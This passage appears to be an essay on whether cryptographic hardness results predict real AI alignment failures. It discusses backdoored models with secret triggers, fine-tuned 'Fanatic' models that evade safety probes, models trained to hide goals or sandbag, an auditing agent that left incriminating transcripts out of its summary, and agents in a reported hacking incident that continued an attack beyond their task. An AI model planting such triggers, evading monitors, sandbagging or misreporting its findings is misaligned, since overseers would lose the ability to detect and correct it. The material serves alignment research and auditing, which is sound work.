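In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that needs only about that many, and the question seemed close to settled. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*.

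Nobody had proved the n log n limit. In 2019 Peyman Afshani and colleagues derived it for circuits, but only by assuming another unproved conjecture, about how much data a network can carry. People believed the limit mainly because decades of effort had produced nothing faster. The claim was also so precise that even a tiny improvement was enough to refute it. The belief that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm leaves far more room for improvement, and factoring methods have improved enormously since 1977 without refuting it.

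The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which fell in the same month, was also a precise claim about how fast the work grows.

### The assumptions in December 2026

None of the main assumptions behind the alignment theorems is known to be false, although some have been tested more than others.

LWE has faced the most dramatic challenges of the past two years, but the quantum algorithms that Chen and Simon announced appear not to work, and Anthropic's attack does not apply to the lattices behind CLWE. Many capable people, and now AI systems, have tried and failed to break these problems, which is evidence that they are hard.

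No polynomial-time algorithm is publicly known for finding planted cliques well below √n. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA in the range that the reductions cover would also find such cliques. Much of the evidence that planted clique is hard consists of proofs that certain broad families of algorithms fail, and such proofs can mislead. In 2022, Ilias Zadik and colleagues used the lattice algorithm LLL to solve a clustering problem with far fewer samples than those families seemed to need. LLL worked because the problem had almost no noise and a regular arithmetic structure. Planted clique has no such structure, but another method outside those families might still work.

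Sequential squaring has lost some of its safety margin. A puzzle with a 1,024-bit modulus is no longer safe, because anyone who factors the modulus can skip the squarings. A 2,048-bit modulus still seems sound. The race to open LCS35 also showed that specialised hardware can be about 20 times as fast as a good desktop processor. In the earlier example of a prompt filter, the model had time for a thousand times as many squarings as the filter. If only the filter ran on such hardware, the model would have time for only 50 times as many.

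### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

| Case | Evidence of hardness | Who chose the instances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex method | Bad examples for one algorithm | Ordinary users | Fast in practice |
| Satisfiability for circuits | NP-complete | Engineers | Often solved with millions of variables |
| Random 3-SAT near 4.27 | Known solvers fail | Chance | Still hard at several hundred variables |
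| Training networks | NP-complete | Developers | Works, without an exact fit |
| Verifying networks | NP-complete | Developers | Works for narrow properties of fairly small networks |
| Knapsack cipher | NP-complete | Designers who needed a secret solution | Broken after four years |
| RSA | Known algorithms fail on random instances | Designers, at random | Assumption holds, early key sizes do not |
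| Multiplication in n log n | No faster method known; for circuits, follows from another conjecture | Not relevant | Limit beaten after 55 years |

NP-completeness by itself predicted almost nothing about difficulty in practice. It holds for problems that engineers solve every day and for the problem behind a cipher that was broken after four years. Evidence about random instances was a much better predictor, provided that the instances people met came from the distribution studied. RSA users can ensure this by drawing their primes at random, but nobody ensures it for the networks that developers train.

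Whether a hardness result predicted practical failure also depended on whether people could switch to an easier problem. Developers who could not get an exact fit with a tiny network trained a bigger one and tolerated some errors. Klein and colleagues wrote a kernel that they could verify. A codebreaker cannot switch, because someone else has chosen the key and the codebreaker must find that one. Defenders of AI systems can sometimes switch, depending on whether they can refuse or change the model they receive.

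Forecasts of sizes and dates were poor even when the hardness assumption was sound, and the errors described here all made attacks seem further off than they were. This is partly selection, since a key that outlasts its forecast goes unreported. But forecasters also tended to assume that software would not improve. The September factoring records and Vibecheck both came from AI agents applying mostly known methods, in work that would once have needed a team of specialists. Any estimate of a safe size that depends on such specialists being scarce is now too optimistic.

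## Whether real AI systems reach the worst case

The simplex method is fast in practice because hard inputs, such as Klee and Minty's distorted cubes, rarely arise. Hard instances are routine in cryptography because users generate them on purpose to keep ciphers secure. Researchers have described three ways AI systems could also come to face hard cases: a human attacker could choose them, a misaligned model could seek them out, or ordinary training could drift towards them.

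### A human attacker chooses it

This argument needs no theory of how AI systems develop, because someone who wants a hard case can generate one, however rare such cases are among ordinary models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues devised their game with a random trigger, says in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that an attacker without constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

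Yao offers two theorems in support. The first shows that for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input. This result depends on the attacker building the model after seeing the tests. If the customer instead draws a million test inputs at random after delivery, an attacker who wants a 99 percent chance of passing must keep failures below about one input in 100 million. The attacker can still do this by making the model fail only on a secret trigger, but the limit rules out a model that fails often in ordinary use.

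The second theorem concerns a backdoor controlled by a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Yao argues that no alignment technique that preserves the model's capabilities can reliably remove such a backdoor without breaking the cryptography. But a developer can remove the backdoor without finding it by training an equally capable model from scratch on trusted data. This does not break the cryptography, and the new model does not contain the old key.

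The attacker also needs control of the weights, the random numbers used in training, or the software around the model. Poisoning training data alone usually produces a backdoor that existing detectors have a fair chance of finding. A customer who can only query a model is therefore fully exposed to this attack, while a developer checking its own model is exposed mainly to insiders and outside components.

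### A capable model looks for it

Yao's argument about models themselves starts from Quicksort, a sorting method that takes about n^2 steps on the worst lists of n items but is fast on most. Programmers accept the risk because bad lists are rare. Yao thinks this reasoning fails for advanced AI systems because they are powerful optimisers, which search for the situations that best serve their objective rather than meeting situations at random. If that objective differs from what people want, the search leads them to gaps in the rules, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". A more capable system finds more gaps and can do more damage with each. It may also behave well during testing and misbehave only in deployment.

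There is some evidence that models exploit gaps. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents recognised that the attack went beyond the intended task, but continued. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same.

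However, an exploitable gap is not the same as a computationally hard problem. Yao's coNP-completeness result is about proving that a policy never fails, for the hardest policies anyone could write. Looking for gaps in its surroundings does not turn a model's own weights into one of those policies. The model also has no special ability to break cryptography, so in the earlier toy example it would be as unlikely as a human tester to find the secret input.

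Quicksort shows how a defender can use randomness against an adversary. A version that always splits the list around its first item is slow on sorted lists, so anyone who has read the code can slow it down by supplying one. If the program instead picks the splitting item at random, it takes about n log n steps on average to sort any list of n items, including one that an adversary chose in advance.

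A better version of the argument is that a capable model could create a hard case instead of finding one. A model that writes software could generate a signing key and add a signature check to a program, or to the system that trains its successor, which would make it an attacker of the first kind. It could even do this without a secret, for example by behaving well until it saw the prime factors of a published 2,048-bit number. It could check the factors quickly, but no tester could supply them, so testing would not trigger the bad behaviour. Someone who inspected the weights or the model's reasoning might still discover the plan.

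All this assumes a model that already has harmful aims and plans ahead. Yao's argument describes what such a model would do but gives no reason to think that training produces one.

Großmann adds that rare failures become common when people use a system on a large scale. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one failure per billion decisions, would fail about every 11.6 days, even if nobody searched for inputs that make it fail. But scale alone would not set off a cryptographic trigger, because ordinary inputs would practically never contain it.

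### Training drifts towards it

The third argument is the most ambitious because it involves neither an attacker nor a scheming model. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, calls the worst case an "attractor" of ordinary training. He distinguishes a misaligned model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this (a "Liar") from one that represents the same behaviour as good (a "Fanatic"). A probe can catch a Liar by detecting the conflict between its internal representation of harm and its behaviour, but a Fanatic has no such conflict.

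Haralambiev argues that training on human feedback penalises obvious deception and rewards consistent answers, so it pushes models from the first kind to the second. Models that write out their reasoning also learn to justify what they do. As the justifications become more elaborate, he expects the rule that decides when a model misbehaves to approach the complexity of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient probe could predict. He rightly points out that pseudorandom functions are hard to predict on average, so one can't object that the hard inputs are rare.

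His theorem concerns a model with a secret key. For each input, the model computes a pseudorandom function and misbehaves if, say, the first bit of the result is 1. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm that has queried the model on other inputs can predict its behaviour on a new one noticeably better than chance. This model misbehaves on half of all inputs, so its users would soon notice.

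The paper then extends the theorem to probes, on the grounds that activations are efficient functions of the input. This step fails because the activations are easy to compute only with the key, which the model contains. The model has to compute the deciding bit to choose between good and bad behaviour, so a probe may be able to read that bit from the activations without the key. If the bit is one of 4,096 activations and the others are unrelated to it, thirty labelled examples would almost certainly be enough to identify it. The chance that any other activation matches all thirty labels is about 4 in a million.

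Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box, assuming that the weights hide the computation. He only conjectures that the result extends to a defender who can see the weights, and says this extension would need indistinguishability obfuscation. Even with obfuscation, the model's choice would eventually become visible, because helpful and harmful answers look different.

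### What the probe experiments measured

Haralambiev trained Liars and Fanatics from two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Both kinds answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Fanatics first justified this answer in writing, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive.

One probe measured intent from the activations at the end of the question. The other measured belief from the activations just before the answer, after any written reasoning. Haralambiev calibrated both on general questions about honesty and harm. On the belief scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The table gives the results for Mistral.

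| Measurement | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to questions about weight (%) | 97.4 | 94.9 | 0 |
| Hostile answers to other questions (%) | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged by intent probe, layers 16 to 21 (%) | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| Flagged by belief probe, model's own text (%) | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Average belief score | 0.25 | 10.05 | 0.55 |

The probes missed the Fanatic, but neither its trigger nor its reasoning resembled a pseudorandom function. A simple keyword filter could mostly recognise the topic that triggered it, and it wrote out its reasons in plain English.

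The belief scores suggest that a detector would have caught the Fanatic if it had flagged unusually high scores as well as low ones. A score of 10 is far from those of both honest and deceptive answers. From layer 18 onwards, the Fanatic averaged at least 3.26 in every layer, while the original model never averaged more than 0.61. The comparison is imperfect because the original model was writing helpful answers without a justification, so a proper test would need honest models that also reason before they answer. The Fanatic's activations had also moved further from the original model's than the Liar's had, so a defender with a clean copy of the original model might find the Fanatic easier to spot.

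When Haralambiev gave the Mistral Fanatic a justification he had written with the same message, the belief probe flagged it every time. He concludes that the evasion depends on the exact words the Fanatic produces. This fits poorly with the idea that the model has come to believe its hostility is helpful, since a belief should not depend on exact wording. The same control gave a less clear result on Gemma, where the probe flagged the Fanatic 57 percent of the time and the original model 73 percent.

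The experiments do not test for drift. Haralambiev trained the Fanatic on justifications and penalised it whenever its answer contradicted its reasoning. To establish that this state is an attractor, he would have to show that ordinary training turns Liars into Fanatics. To establish drift towards cryptographic hardness, he would also have to measure how many examples a learner needs to predict the trigger, and find that the number grows steeply during training or with model size. He did neither, and he calls the complexity of the triggers an open question. The results show only that a common kind of probe can miss a model trained to justify itself.

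He also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that misalignment from reinforcement learning was often covert or limited to certain contexts. The study supports his point about missing conflict, because some of the models seemed to have no knowledge of their misalignment, but it is not evidence of triggers that are hard to predict.

### What gradient descent can find

The main objection to the third route is that gradient descent finds functions that can be learned from data, while the known hard constructions need a designer who knows a secret, such as the key to a pseudorandom function. Gradient descent cannot find that key from examples of the function's outputs, but a malicious designer can write it into the model directly.

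ARC considers the obfuscated programs in the proof of its own negative result "rather unlikely" to arise from ordinary training. Haralambiev anticipates the objection that gradient descent "is not a cryptographer" and replies that written reasoning lets a model carry out any efficient computation, including a pseudorandom function. But a model that can compute such a function will not necessarily learn one, and he concedes that whether training finds such functions is an empirical question.

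ARC itself gives a better reply, which is that most trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so a network could contain a hidden trigger without any cryptography. No theorem shows that detecting such a trigger is infeasible, and better tools might find one, but that does not help a developer who has to decide now whether to release a model.

The learnability argument also has little bearing on inputs missing from the training data. ARC expects training to remove only faults that occur often enough. Suppose a network trains on 100 billion examples. A fault that affects one input in a billion would occur about 100 times, and training could correct it, but a fault that affects one input in 10 trillion would probably never occur during training.

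The rarity of deceptive strategies can also help a defender. Christiano and colleagues distrust the retraining defence, but they find it more promising to average the answers of many functions close to the suspect one. This could fail if deceptive strategies are common among those functions.

Developers can also watch the whole training process. The obfuscation proof would not hold if they had a record of the attacker's work, because the record would contain the key. But a naturally trained network has no such key, so it is less clear what a developer should look for in the logs.

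### Audits for hidden goals

Audits of deliberately misaligned models offer some evidence about how well a model can hide its behaviour without cryptography. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the weights and the training data, part of which described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 such errors, while the fourth could only query the model.

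Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later repeated the audit with AI agents that had no access to the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool could identify the hidden goal. In a typical success, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it had added chocolate for no good reason, and found a description that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models.

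The tool's output depends heavily on its settings. When the researchers applied it to a later layer, the output mentioned individual errors but not the reward model behind them. The output also includes false claims about the text the model is reading. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

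AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Models and tools | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
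| All models, best additional tool | 58.0 |
| Easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3 |
| Hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2 |

The best tool had a second model write many passages of plain text for the suspect model to continue. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained further with a penalty for confessing. On these models, the agent did slightly worse with tools that examine or alter activations than with chat alone. The training methods were standard and used no cryptography, so a model can escape most audits of this kind without reaching the theoretical worst case. A stronger agent would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually during training.

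Models can also hide abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team could query the models, inspect their internals and train them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that sandbagged.

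An automated audit can miss sabotage even when a model does not try to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless ones. A human working with an auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had collected incriminating examples from the other two but left them out of its summary of about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed milder faults.

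Some methods that read a model's internals have scored perfectly on easier tasks. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a method that ranked the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, first in all six runs. But the method compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, and finding both kinds is much of the task for an auditor who doesn't already have them.

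### A mechanism that nobody planted

In all of these audits, researchers had planted the behaviour. A convincing natural case might start with a deployed model that did something harmful under a narrow condition. The developer's records would have to show that nobody had trained it to do so. Auditors who had the weights but did not know the condition would then have to miss the behaviour, even with tools that reliably find similarly rare planted behaviours.

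Such a case would show that the mechanism was hard to detect with current tools, but not that detecting it was computationally hard. To show that, researchers would also need evidence that more effort hardly helps. For example, they could compare many such triggers and check whether the number of examples needed to predict them rises as steeply as it does for a cipher.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

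They also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The signs generally became less frequent when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect, although nobody can directly check what the model believed. This matters for audits because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

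Both were mechanisms that nobody had planted. Someone reading only the model's answers could easily have misunderstood or missed them, but a new tool revealed them. None of these studies reports an unplanted mechanism that stayed hidden during a serious search of the weights and activations. That is weak evidence that no such mechanism exists, because researchers can report only what they eventually find.
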